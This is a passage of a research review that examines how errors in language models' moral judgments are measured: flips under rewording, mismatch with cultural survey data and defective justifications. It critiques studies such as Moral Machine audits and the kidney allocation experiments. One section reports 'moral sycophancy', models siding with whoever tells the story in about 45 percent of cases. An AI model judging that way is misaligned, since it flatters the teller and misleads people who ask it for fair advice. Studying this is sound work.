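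For 200 of the posts, they also collected 15 answers per model and computed the normalised entropy, −(Σ pₖ log pₖ) / log K, where pₖ is the share of answers that give verdict k and K is the number of possible verdicts, here five. The result is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they are spread evenly over the five verdicts. A split of 12 to 3 gives about 0.31. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.04 and DeepSeek V3 averaged 0.16.

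An earlier measure, semantic graph entropy, also applied information theory to a model's answers to equivalent moral questions. Bonagiri and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and found that leading models of the time answered such questions inconsistently. The more recent studies mostly count flips, which are easier to trace to a cause.

Newer models seem more consistent. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, ran five of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, three times on 100 scenarios. The verdict varied across runs on 0 to 7 scenarios, depending on the model and its settings. But Madur offered only two verdicts, which leaves less room for variation than five verdicts would. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of healthcare decisions, models answered on five- and seven-point scales. Over ten runs, the median model gave its most common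 answer 63 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the question. Much of that variation may be between neighbouring points on the scale, which barely counts as contradiction.

If a test forces a model to choose between two acceptable options, the model can choose differently on different runs without contradicting itself, unless it also calls the rejected option wrong.

The effect of rewording a prompt can be compared with the variation between identical runs. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva made trivial edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, 7.5 percent of verdicts changed, roughly as many as would change through repetition alone. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3 percent. Changing the format of the question had about as large an effect. On unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed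 22.8 percent of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) changed 22.5 percent. The models in Madur's study gave the same verdict on 9 or 10 of 10 paraphrased pairs, but that is a very small sample.

Sensitivity to format can make a model appear to have moral preferences that it lacks. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined a 2024 study by Takemoto, in which language models chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The models picked "Case 1" or "Case 2", and Takemoto inferred from their choices how much they valued, for example, saving the young or saving more lives. When Oh and Demberg relabelled the options "(A)" and "(B)", almost all the apparent preferences of Llama 2 7B reversed. In Takemoto's data, the option that saved more lives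 was also labelled "Case 1" about three quarters of the time, as was the option that saved pets rather than people. A model that tended to pick "Case 1" regardless of its content would therefore appear to prefer saving more lives and saving pets over people.

Oh and Demberg then balanced the data and tried 16 versions of the prompt, varying features such as labels, order and punctuation. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 on 12.6 percent of the dilemmas, and three smaller models did so on at most 1.3 percent. This test is demanding because a single differing answer fails it. A typical change to the prompt altered 16 percent of the 70B model's answers with the "Case" labels and 25 percent with the letters. The larger models answered consistently when one option killed people and the other spared them, so they could evidently follow the instructions, and their inconsistency came from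 the dilemmas. All of these models are now old.

### Answers that entail one another

Approving of an action rules out opposing it, so a model that answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" should answer "no" to "Do you oppose?". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on such questions about 20 dilemmas, over 1.35 million trials in total. Every configuration showed some bias from the form of the answer. The bias was largest in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off, which leaned strongly towards the word "no" and less strongly towards whichever option came last.

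Huang models the probability that a model endorses an action as p± = σ((θ ± m)/s). Here θ is the model's underlying stance on the dilemma, from −1 to 1, and m is the effect of the answer format, which raises the probability in one version of the question and lowers it in the other. The value of s determines how gradually the verdict changes with the stance, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

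If m = 0.3 and s = 0.2, a model with a firm stance of 0.9 endorses the action with probability 0.998 in one version and 0.95 in the other, so it contradicts itself about 5 percent of the time. With a stance of 0, the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18, and it contradicts itself about 70 percent of the time. The bias is the same in both cases, so the contradiction rate depends heavily on how close the model's stance on the chosen dilemmas is to 0.

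Huang also let the models answer in their own words and had other models classify the decisions. These decisions agreed well with the stances Huang had measured by numerical ratings (median correlation 0.87). For these models at least, many contradictions seem to come from the answer format, and the underlying judgments seem fairly stable.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, questioned eight models about the Chinese regulations on assisted reproduction. Two of the questions tested the same rule, that clinics may use one donor's sperm to impregnate at most five women, and several models contradicted themselves by answering the two differently.

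Another of Xu and colleagues' examples is less clear. Models had to identify which of five procedures are explicitly prohibited. Several selected in vitro fertilisation with human gametes and transplanting a monkey zygote into a human uterus, but not gestating a human embryo in a baboon or fusing a horse egg with human sperm. Xu and colleagues argue that each procedure on the list is more controversial than the one before, so anyone who prohibits the earlier ones should also prohibit the later ones. They regard the answers as alien to human moral reasoning.

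The answers are odd, but the question was about what the rules explicitly prohibit, and rules can prohibit a minor offence while omitting a worse one. The order of the list is also doubtful, since the item after the baboon, transplanting human liver stem cells into another species, is surely less troubling. Xu and colleagues report no counts for such errors and did not give the questions to people, so the claim that people don't make such mistakes is only an impression.

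### Principles and particular judgments

A model can also state a principle and then judge a case in a way that conflicts with it. This inconsistency is harder to establish because most principles allow exceptions. Xu and colleagues found that models could recite regulations on request but often failed to cite them when advising patients. This omission is a contradiction only if the advice breaks the regulations.

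Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Conscience conflict?*, looked for stable principles in models' responses to six long dilemmas. They ran five open models ten times on each dilemma, collected 300 choices with written justifications, and labelled the main ethical framework in each justification. The models moved between frameworks from one dilemma to the next, which Hota and Jokinen interpret as a lack of moral coherence. In one story, an engineer can save more than 50 people on a collapsing bridge by cutting power to a hospital, which puts three to five patients at risk. The models' justifications for that story were largely utilitarian, while many of their justifications for a story about a promotion appealed to character.

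This is weak evidence of incoherence. The bridge story depends on numbers and the promotion story on loyalty and honesty, and many sensible people think all of these matter. Only someone committed to a single theory would have to reason about both stories the same way. One person did all the labelling, so it is unclear whether another reader would have seen the same shifts.

A model's stated principle may have little to do with its verdict. Madur asked models to name the framework behind each verdict. Switching on a model's reasoning mode changed the named framework in 9 to 19 percent of scenarios, but the verdict in only 1 to 9 percent.

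### A test that uses modal logic

Nokhiz and colleagues avoid the problem of shifting frameworks by holding the framework fixed. In one of the four scenarios they wrote, a woman with late-stage dementia wakes every morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. The others concern a library budget, a choice between two hospital programmes, and the dismissal of a remorseful employee.

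For each scenario, they wrote three prompts for each of three stances: deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each prompt consists of the scenario, a sentence that suggests the stance without naming it, and the question "Is this morally correct?" They gave all 36 prompts to three models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

Gemini-based agents and human annotators then translated each answer into modal logic, which adds symbols for necessity and possibility to ordinary logic. Deontic logic, a branch of modal logic, has symbols for what is obligatory (O) and permissible (P). Finally, Nokhiz and colleagues paired up the three answers for each scenario, stance and model, and counted the pairs that conflicted.

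One of their examples, slightly simplified, comes from Llama's answers to two utilitarian prompts about the library. D stands for sharing the money among the smaller branches, and E stands for giving priority to the busy ones.

1. The translation of one answer includes O(D): sharing is obligatory.
2. The translation of the other includes P(E): favouring the busy branches is permissible.
3. Funds are limited, so doing D rules out E. If D is obligatory, E is therefore not permissible, or ¬P(E).
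4. P(E) and ¬P(E) contradict each other.

The logic is sound, but the contradiction depends on the translation. In the first answer, Llama called sharing "morally justifiable" and "morally correct", which need not mean obligatory. In the second, it wrote only that favouring the busy branches "could be considered morally justifiable" from a utilitarian perspective, then preferred a more equal approach. Translating the first answer as P(D) instead of O(D) removes the contradiction, because two incompatible options can both be permissible.

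The study's best-known figure, a contradiction rate of 78 percent, comes from the dementia scenario with deontological prompts, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. No other combination of scenario and stance exceeded 33 percent. The published results add up to 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18 percent.

Even the seven conflicts are questionable. In the one that Nokhiz and colleagues work through in detail, Llama made the rightness of the choice depend on motives and consequences in one answer, and on weighing honesty against harm in the other. They infer that a description would then be equivalent to an obligation, and conclude that the two sets of statements do not completely align. But the statements could both be true, so they do not contradict each other. In both answers Llama was sympathetic to the lie, with reservations.

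The three prompts also differ in more than wording. One is about whether it is right to lie to the mother, while the other two are about telling her the truth, so someone who consistently defended the lie would answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the others. With only one answer per prompt, some of the conflicts may be ordinary variation between runs. The 78 percent is not a usable estimate of how often language models contradict themselves, because it comes from only four scenarios and small, mostly older models. The method is still useful because it requires researchers to write down exactly which statements they think conflict.

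### Consistent and wrong

A model with consistently bad judgment passes any test that checks only for contradictions. For example, one of the best models that Xu and colleagues tested encouraged an infertile couple to accept a sperm donation from the wife's brother. It could give that advice every time without contradicting itself.

An experiment in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) shows more directly that a model can become more consistent without judging better. Before training, the model changed its answer in 14.3 percent of cases when the answer options were reversed. Training it on moral argumentation, with rewards from the model itself, cut this to 6.6 percent. Its "moral sycophancy", the tendency to side with whoever tells the story, barely fell, from 45.3 to 44.0 percent. Showing the untrained model a few arbitrary examples reduced the answer changes even further, to 4.3 percent,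 but sycophancy was 48.8 percent.

Defenders of the view can reply that they take a contradiction as proof of an error but never claimed that a consistent model makes none. The sycophancy result even supports their view, because a model that sides with each party in turn contradicts itself about who was right, and a broader consistency test would have caught that. Broader tests should also catch many prejudices, since researchers can swap the people in a story and see whether the verdict changes. But they won't catch a model that applies a terrible principle to everyone alike.

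### People are inconsistent too

People's moral judgments also shift with the framing of a question, and these shifts are errors in people too, so it is fair to count them as errors in a model. Someone who notices that they have given opposite verdicts on the same act will usually feel they have to revise one.

Models also seem to be worse than people in this respect. Huang cites 2025 work by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, who found that models gave the same answer to "approve" and "oppose" questions far more often than expected from human sensitivity to framing. Oh and Demberg cite a study in which small changes that people are known to withstand, such as typos, significantly altered models' survey answers.

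The objection affects what counts as a good score. If thoughtful people reverse a tenth of their verdicts on hard dilemmas when asked again a month later, it is odd to demand a flip rate of zero from a model. Setting a fair standard would require giving people the same pairs of questions, which Nokhiz and colleagues did not do.

### Like cases that may not be alike

All of these tests assume that the paired cases are morally equivalent, but sometimes they aren't. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that retelling a story from another point of view can change how deliberate an act seems or how close the people seem. In one post they used, a man had questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. When they replaced his closing question, whether he was in the wrong, with a statement that he didn't think he was, three of the four models switched from blaming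 nobody to blaming him. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva class this edit as persuasion and don't expect verdicts to stay the same after it. The change in verdict is arguably justified, because a man who doubts himself deserves a gentler verdict than one who doesn't.

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by making only changes that couldn't matter morally. Changing an act's label from "Case 1" to "(A)" doesn't make the act wrong, yet Oh and Demberg found many judgments that flipped after such a change. For larger edits, researchers can ask readers whether anything important has changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers check 100 edited posts, and both found the core conflict intact in every one.

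However, deciding which differences matter is itself a moral judgment. The view therefore requires some moral agreement about which differences are irrelevant, though much less than an answer key requires. Communities can disagree even about that. For example, one reader may consider it trivial that the other person in a quarrel is ten years older, while another may see it as a reason for deference.

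## The view that an error is a mismatch with a community's moral judgments

Another view of error takes a community's shared moral judgments as the standard, so a model errs when its own judgments differ from them systematically. One reader may think that age calls for deference and another that it is trivial, and each may be judging as the people around them do. The FAULT categories of tilted values and framework misfits rest on this view.

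### Why a mismatch counts as an error

People in many societies use the same few models, so a model's default priorities affect users in all of them. Suppose a model usually advises adults to put their own plans ahead of their parents' wishes. That advice may suit most users in one country and seem callous to most users in another. A human adviser with the same habit would affect a few hundred people, who could ask someone else.

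Tests for contradictions can't detect this problem, because a model can give the typical American answer in every language.

The view is most convincing for norms that a community partly creates by following them. If everyone at a clinic expects old people to go first, an old man who arrives just before closing time relies on that expectation, and a robot that first helps a younger patient who arrived earlier treats him unfairly. The same choice might be fair in a town where people expect a strict queue.

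Defenders of the view can accept that morality is more than local custom. They can hold that some acts are wrong everywhere and that, among the remaining choices, the people who live with the results should set the priorities.

### Whom a robot should help first

Ng and Kasneci (2026) built a detailed typology on this view in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*. They worry that robots controlled by language models will have to decide who gets scarce help, and that a small bias, repeated often enough, will give some groups less access to it.

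They took their record of human priorities from the Moral Machine experiment, a website that asked visitors in 2016 and 2017 whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. About 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories made some 40 million choices. From these, the researchers behind the experiment estimated, for example, how much more often people in each country spared the young than the old, averaging over the other differences between the characters. The website then rescales each country's effect:

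score = (country's effect − smallest effect) / (largest effect − smallest effect)

The country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the one with the strongest gets 1. Japan's score for sparing the larger group is 0.00, but Japanese respondents were still 37 percentage points more likely to spare the larger group than the smaller one. Every country in the data favours the many, the young and people of higher status, and the countries differ only in how strongly.

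Ng and Kasneci changed the question from "whom to spare" to "whom to assist first". They wrote nine scenarios, one for each combination of three settings (care, education and public services) and three trade-offs (many or few, young or old, higher or lower status). In one, a rehabilitation robot can treat either a chief executive or a homeless patient, and whoever misses the session risks a setback.

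GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite answered the scenarios in English for the United States, Spanish for Mexico, Chinese for China and Japanese for Japan. The plain prompt didn't mention a country. A second version named the country, a third also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a fourth added examples of local tendencies. Each model answered each scenario 100 times with each prompt in each language, which produced 57,600 decisions in 576 cells, one for each combination of model, scenario, prompt and language.

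A Moral Machine score and a model's choice rate are on different scales, so Ng and Kasneci compare only the order of the countries. They use Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of countries. A pair is concordant if the country with the stronger human preference also gets the higher rate from the model, discordant if the order is reversed, and tied if the rates are equal. Then

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

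A value of 1 means the model reproduces the human order exactly, and −1 means the model reverses it. The table below combines the real scores for sparing the many with invented rates for a model.

| Country | Moral Machine score | Model chooses the many | Local concordance | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.68 | 1.00 | +3 | Rigid tracking |
| Mexico | 0.53 | 0.80 | +1 | Calibrated |
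| China | 0.21 | 0.40 | +1 | Gradient-sensitive overshoot |
| Japan | 0.00 | 0.90 | −1 | Gradient inverted |

Four countries make six pairs. The model orders four of them correctly, placing the United States above the other three countries and Mexico above China. It gets the other two wrong by placing Japan above Mexico and China. Tau is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

Local concordance applies the same count to a single country, subtracting its discordant pairs from its concordant pairs. Japan has one concordant pair and two discordant pairs, so its local concordance is −1, which shows that the model's treatment of Japan is what lowers tau.

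Ng and Kasneci also categorize each cell by whether the model leans the same way as people, choosing the many, the young or the higher-status person in at least half of its runs. Finally, they check whether the choice varies, and call a cell rigid if at least 95 percent of the runs agree. The results for each country, as percentages of its 144 cells, were as follows.

| Category | Definition | English (US) | Spanish (Mexico) | Chinese (China) | Japanese (Japan) |
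|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Tracks the human order, leans the same way as people, varies | 9.7 | 9.7 | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Rigid tracking | Tracks the order and leans the same way, but hardly varies | 20.8 | 22.2 | 13.2 | 9.0 |
| Gradient-sensitive overshoot | Tracks the order but leans the opposite way | 8.3 | 8.3 | 18.1 | 27.1 |
| Gradient erased | Local concordance of 0 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 30.6 | 26.4 |
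| Gradient inverted | Reverses the order but leans the same way | 16.0 | 11.1 | 27.8 | 23.6 |
| Non-tracking contradiction | Doesn't track the order, leans the opposite way, varies | 5.6 | 9.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Non-tracking rigidity | Doesn't track the order, leans the opposite way, hardly varies | 11.1 | 11.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

The definitions overlap as written, because a cell with a local concordance of 0 that leans the opposite way fits both "gradient erased" and one of the last two categories. "Erased" does not always mean that the model treated all four countries identically, since one concordant pair, one discordant pair and one tie also add up to 0.

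Overall, tau was +0.086, so the models barely followed the human order. Mistral Large had the highest tau, at +0.315, and the other three were between −0.05 and +0.07. In about half of the cells, the model made the same choice all 100 times. The preference for the many was especially fixed, and 83 percent of GPT-4o's cells on that trade-off were "erased". Choices on status varied widely between models. In English, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person in 3 percent of runs on average, and Gemini did so in 90 percent.

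Ng and Kasneci conclude that the models are calibrated nearly twice as well for Western contexts. Calibrated and rigidly tracking cells together make up about 31 percent in English and 32 percent in Spanish, but 19 percent in Chinese and 17 percent in Japanese. This comparison leaves out the overshooting cells, which also track the human order. The Western advantage disappears when they are included, with 44 percent for Japanese, 40 for Spanish, 39 for English and 37 for Chinese.

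The advantage probably comes from where the countries rank in the human order. The United States and Mexico have the two highest scores on all three trade-offs. If a model almost always chooses the many, it tracks the order for the United States as soon as it chooses them less often in other countries. For Japan, it tracks the order only if it chooses them less often in Japanese, and a large enough drop counts as overshoot. Ng and Kasneci note that much of the success in English comes from a fixed rule that happens to fit.

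Naming the country in the prompt made no difference to tau, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to −0.08. Adding examples of local tendencies raised it to +0.32. But Ng and Kasneci wrote those examples to agree with the Moral Machine scores, so a model could improve just by following them. They reply that the gains were uneven, and that the examples reduced tracking on the choice between many and few. This shows that the models didn't always follow the examples, but the improvements could still have come from following them.

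A further weakness is that the larger group, the young and the higher-status person were always option A. Oh and Demberg found that models can strongly prefer a particular label or position. Ng and Kasneci checked for this by subtracting the same small amount from every rate. That can hardly change the order of the countries, so it wouldn't reveal a bias that is stronger in one language than in another.

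### Comparisons with surveys

Surveys cover many more countries and topics. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) compared 20 models with the World Values Survey (55 countries, 19 topics) and a 2013 Pew Research Center survey (39 countries, 8 topics). For each country and topic, such as divorce in Egypt, they asked each model to recall the local norms, reason about whether the behaviour is acceptable "in that culture", and give a score from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable). The scores of the best model, Claude 3 Opus, had a correlation of 0.90 with the World Values Survey averages. Across all models, the correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for other regions.

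The correlation of 0.90 and the tau of 0.09 are compatible because the two studies test different things. Mohammadi and colleagues asked what people in a country think, which is a factual question, while Ng and Kasneci asked the model to choose. A model can correctly report that Japanese respondents care less than Americans do about how many people are helped, and still always choose to help the larger group.

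A positive correlation is also easier to achieve than a positive tau. People almost everywhere judge terrorism more harshly than drinking, so a model that gave every country the world average for each topic would have a positive correlation, perhaps a high one, even though it captured no cultural differences. This would not raise tau, which compares countries on the same question.

The way a model is asked also affects how closely its ratings match survey responses. In the earlier *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for a numerical rating without first having it recall the local norms. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.50 with the World Values Survey, compared with 0.89 for the same model in *EvalMORAAL*.

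Both studies break the errors down by topic. In *EvalMORAAL*, the best group of models was off by 0.41 on average for political violence and by 0.37 for terrorism and wife beating, but by only 0.17 for drinking alcohol. In the earlier study, which tested mostly older models, political violence was also the hardest topic, followed by suicide.

*Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) compared six open-weight models' answers to the moral foundations questionnaire MFQ-2 with the answers of people in 19 countries. The models answered the questionnaire 50 times for each country, with the country named in the prompt. People's answers varied most between countries on authority, loyalty and purity. Llama 3.1 8B showed little of this variation on authority and loyalty. Larger models did not reliably match people's answers better, and all the models matched answers from Japan poorly.

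Münker concludes that language models flatten moral diversity, but his results are more mixed. Mistral 7B's answers differed significantly between countries on only 2 of the 36 questions, while Qwen 2.5 7B's did on 34, and Qwen's answers were also the closest to people's overall. The size of the mismatches is hard to judge. One reported distance for Japan is 4.3, but the largest possible gap on a scale from 1 to 5 is 4, so the distances can't be ordinary averages of scale points.

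### Morals drawn from stories

Survey questions are abstract, and people often express their values in less direct ways. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, asked readers for the moral of a story. They chose 14 novels from countries with different main languages and machine-translated a plot summary of each into all 14 languages. Three people wrote a moral for each version, which gave 588 morals. Wu and Piper also gave the task to several models and told them to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

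The study scored how similar the morals were in meaning. The morals written by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were closer to people's morals than two people's morals in the same language were to each other. This can happen because an answer near the middle of a scattered group can be closer to most members than they are to one another. Readers also preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people, even people from their own culture.

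However, the morals that the models drew from stories varied much less across languages than those that people drew. For one story, GPT-4o's moral mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages. The models also favoured widely shared values, such as security and benevolence, and less often drew lessons about power or pleasure.

Wu and Piper see this as cultural flattening, but their human data contain little cultural variation. The morals two people wrote had an average similarity of 0.42 if they wrote in different languages, and only about 0.01 more if they wrote in the same one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Nearly all the variety was between individuals. The models clearly lack that variety, but this doesn't show that they miss what distinguishes Korean readers from Brazilian ones. With one story per country and three readers per version, the study may have been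 too small to measure such differences.

The preference result raises another problem for the mismatch view, because if readers in every community prefer the uniform answer, it is harder to argue that the model imposes it on them. A defender of the view could reply that people may like a well-phrased moral without wanting it to replace all the others.

### Matching a majority and matching a distribution

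When people in a community disagree, a model could match them either by giving the verdict that most of them give or by giving each verdict as often as they do.

Suppose 55 percent of people find an act acceptable. A model that always answers "acceptable" matches the majority, but its answers don't show that almost half the people disagree. If the model instead answers "acceptable" in 55 percent of its runs, it matches the distribution, but 45 percent of its answers go against the majority.

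Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, measured the second kind of match. They collected 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 verdicts from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used, and reworded the dilemmas so that models would be less likely to recognise them. For each dilemma, they asked a model as many times as there were human verdicts, and computed

Δ = |share of people who answer "acceptable" − share of the model's runs that do|

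The best single models had an average Δ of about 0.25, and a panel of different models reached 0.22. For GPT models, Δ was small when nearly everyone agreed and rose to about 0.34 when people split almost evenly. Russo and colleagues conclude that models reproduce human judgments only when consensus is high.

Some of this follows from how Δ is calculated. If a model always gives the majority's verdict, Δ is 0.05 when 95 percent of people agree and 0.45 when 55 percent do. Because the dilemmas are spread evenly from 50 to 100 percent agreement, such a model would average about 0.25. A model that flipped a coin every time would have about the same average, but its errors would be smallest on the most divided dilemmas. The average therefore can't distinguish these two models, but the pattern across levels of agreement can, and it suggests that the real models resemble the one that follows the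 majority.

The models' reasons were also concentrated in a few values. Their ten most common values made up 82 percent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35 percent for people's top ten. Russo and colleagues therefore sampled values from people's comments on similar topics and told the model to judge by them. This reduced Δ from 0.22 to 0.08. They took the values from the same collection of comments that they tested against, so the method may work less well on new dilemmas.

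In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) reused earlier experiments in which people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, based on details such as age, drinking habits and number of dependents. On average, 17 percent of people's choices went against the majority. For the models, which answered the same questions 60 times each, the figure was between 0.2 and 6 percent.

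Models mostly agreed with the majority when the patients differed only in age or drinking, but agreed less often when these considerations conflicted. People generally gave priority to the younger patient but could prefer an older one if the younger drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless, and two other models always chose the lighter drinker.

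People also used an option to flip a coin, but models hardly ever did. They also hardly ever chose statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" when Dickerson and colleagues offered these in place of the coin. This finding is separate from the 17 percent, since a population can be divided even if each member is certain, and a single person can be undecided. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), a Penn State news article about the study, quotes Hosseini's suggestion that people may hesitate "because they don't want to accept agency". If so, it isn't obvious that a model should imitate them.

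Training smaller models on 3,960 of the human decisions made them better at predicting other decisions by the same people, in one case raising accuracy from 58 to 77 percent. The models also learned roughly how often people are undecided and flip the coin, but more than 60 percent of the models' own flips were in cases where the person had made a choice.

Dickerson and colleagues address the objection that comparing one model with many people is unfair. They reply that hospitals or companies would consult a single system repeatedly, so its pattern of answers is what matters. That is true, but it doesn't mean the pattern should copy the population's. In about one case in six, a system that did so would give the kidney, by chance, to the patient most people reject. It would also often contradict itself, which is a serious flaw on the view that errors are contradictions.

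A model giving advice can satisfy both views. Russo and colleagues suggest that it could combine several perspectives in one reply. For instance, it could explain that most people would excuse the act and why a large minority wouldn't, and give the same reply every time. The model would get no credit for this on a test that only counts verdicts over repeated runs.

The models in all of these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the numbers may not hold for current ones.

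### Minorities within a country

A national average can match almost nobody's view. If half of a country thinks divorce is always justifiable and the other half thinks it never is, the average is 0, the midpoint of the scale, and a model that calls divorce somewhat questionable matches it. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that their country scores combine the views of urban and rural people, different generations, and minorities.

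Comparing distributions partly solves this problem, since a 50–50 split no longer looks like general indifference. But it ignores who holds which view. Suppose 30 percent of a country rejects a practice, and nearly all of them belong to one religious minority. A model that condemns the practice in a random 30 percent of conversations matches the distribution, yet gives most members of that minority the majority's answer.

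A better remedy is to record judgments by group and test the model against each group's judgments separately. This takes far more data, and there is no obvious point at which to stop dividing groups, because the members of a religious minority disagree with each other too. Researchers could stop when the differences between groups become small compared with the differences within them.

### When the majority is wrong

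The errors on wife beating show how serious this objection is. The 20 models in *EvalMORAAL* all condemned it, with an average score of −0.87 on a scale that ends at −1, but their average error was 0.37 in the best group and 0.55 in the worst. Since no country can score below −1, most of that error must come from countries whose averages were milder than the models' scores. Some of that mildness is artificial, because Mohammadi and colleagues count missing answers as neutral, but models still lose marks for condemning wife beating more firmly than the country averages do.

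Ng and Kasneci's typology has the same problem with status. Every population in the Moral Machine data favours people of higher status, so a robot counts as calibrated only if it gives the rehabilitation session to the chief executive rather than the homeless patient in at least half of its runs. In English, DeepSeek R1 nearly always chose the lower-status person. Many people would consider those answers the best in the study, but 10 of the model's 12 English cells on status fell in the two worst categories.

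Ng and Kasneci reply that their categories are descriptive. People who deploy a robot can use a mismatch to see where to look, and then decide whether to follow local preferences, apply a universal rule such as a ban on discrimination, or leave the choice to a human. This is sensible advice, but it means dropping the claim that a mismatch is an error in itself. The reply also fits poorly with a list of categories that runs from "calibrated" to what they call the "worst compound failure".

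A defender can keep the stronger claim by limiting it to choices where more than one answer is morally acceptable. This may include whether a robot should help the child or the grandparent first, but it excludes whether a man may beat his wife. Within that range, a community's preferences determine what the model should do, and ignoring them is a real error. But someone has to decide which choices qualify, and if the same community's votes decide, the objection returns. Human rights are an obvious starting point, though people also disagree about what those rights require.

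### Who answered the questions

Most of these records come from people who are easy to reach. The Moral Machine surveyed visitors to its website and identified their countries partly from their internet addresses. Russo and colleagues note that their Reddit users like to discuss personal matters in public. The participants in the kidney experiments came mostly from Western, educated and fairly rich populations. A model's judgments may differ from those of any of these groups and still match those of the wider community.

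This objection concerns the data more than the view, and better samples would resolve it. Ng and Kasneci also hope that comparing only the order of countries makes their results more robust. That works if website visitors differ from the rest of their country's population in roughly the same way everywhere. If visitors are fairly typical in the United States but unusually young and urban in China, even the order could be wrong.

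### From car crashes to robots

People who would sacrifice one pedestrian to save three may not think that a therapy robot should always attend to the larger group. Ng and Kasneci accept that moving a benchmark from one setting to another is risky, but argue that they need only the ranking of countries to carry over. If Americans care more than Japanese people do about the number of people saved in a crash, they may also care more about the number helped in a classroom. Ng and Kasneci admit they can't verify this.

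A national preference for the young in the Moral Machine may not carry over to other choices between young and old. The Moral Machine contrasts young characters with elderly ones, but one of the robot scenarios contrasts a younger college student with an older one. Another trade-off between young and old concerns access to welfare, where need may matter more than age. In Chinese, the models strongly favoured the child over the grandparent in 14 of 16 cells in the care scenario, but leaned towards the older adult, who had chronic needs, in 13 of 16 in the welfare scenario. Plenty of people might make the same distinction, and a single national score for favouring the young can't show whether they would.

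Researchers could settle the matter fairly cheaply by asking people in the four countries whom they want the robot to help first in each of the nine scenarios.

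## The view that an error is a defect in the reasons given

Another view is that a model errs when it gives poor reasons, whatever verdict they support. For example, a robot might help a child before a grandparent because the child's need is more urgent, or because the prompt mentions the child first. The choice is the same either way, so comparing it with people's choices won't reveal which reason led to it.

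### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A correct verdict reached for a bad reason is unreliable, because the same reason will support a wrong verdict in some other case. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) compare moral reasoning with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, so its predictive accuracy wouldn't show that it could do mathematics.

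The case for judging reasons is especially strong when a dilemma is hard. If thoughtful people can defend either verdict on the paternity test, an answer key that accepts only one will mark some good answers wrong. But a good defence of the parents and a good criticism of them will both consider the child, the girlfriend's position and the parents' doubts, and explain why some of these outweigh the others. Researchers can check for this without deciding who is right.

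A person who asks for advice can also check the reasons given for it. For example, a user who reads that the parents are right because addicts always lie can see that the reason is a prejudice.

Few evaluations closely examine a model's reasons. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one collected verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer. Only 33 collected justifications, 23 tested whether models weigh the relevant features of a case, and 3 tested whether models detect that they need more information. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, rather than whether it matched a particular answer.

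### Five defects

Five defects come up repeatedly in this literature. The invented explanations below all concern the parents who demand a paternity test.

| Defect | Invented explanation | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a relevant feature | "It's the parents' money, so they can attach any conditions they like." | It ignores the child and the girlfriend. |
| Weighing a feature badly | "The child may go without medical care, but the parents would feel foolish if they had paid for a stranger's baby." | It puts embarrassment above a child's health. |
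| Failing to notice missing information | "The test is harmless, so she has no reason to object." | It doesn't ask when or how the test would take place, which affects the risk. |
| Reciting theory without applying it | "Utilitarians look at consequences and deontologists look at duties. On balance, the parents are wrong." | It connects neither theory with this family. |
| Reaching a verdict that doesn't follow | "The child's needs come first, and any delay could do harm. The parents should therefore wait for the test." | The reasons support the opposite verdict. |

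Reciting theory is the clearest kind of shallow justification. Nothing in the example is false, but it would fit almost any dilemma.

Some of these defects are much easier to establish than others. Even a reader with no opinion on paternity tests can see when a verdict doesn't follow from the reasons. To call the first explanation incomplete, a reader has to think that the child matters, which few people would deny. Bad weighing is the hardest to establish, because people who agree on all the relevant features can still disagree about which matters most.

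### Picking out what matters

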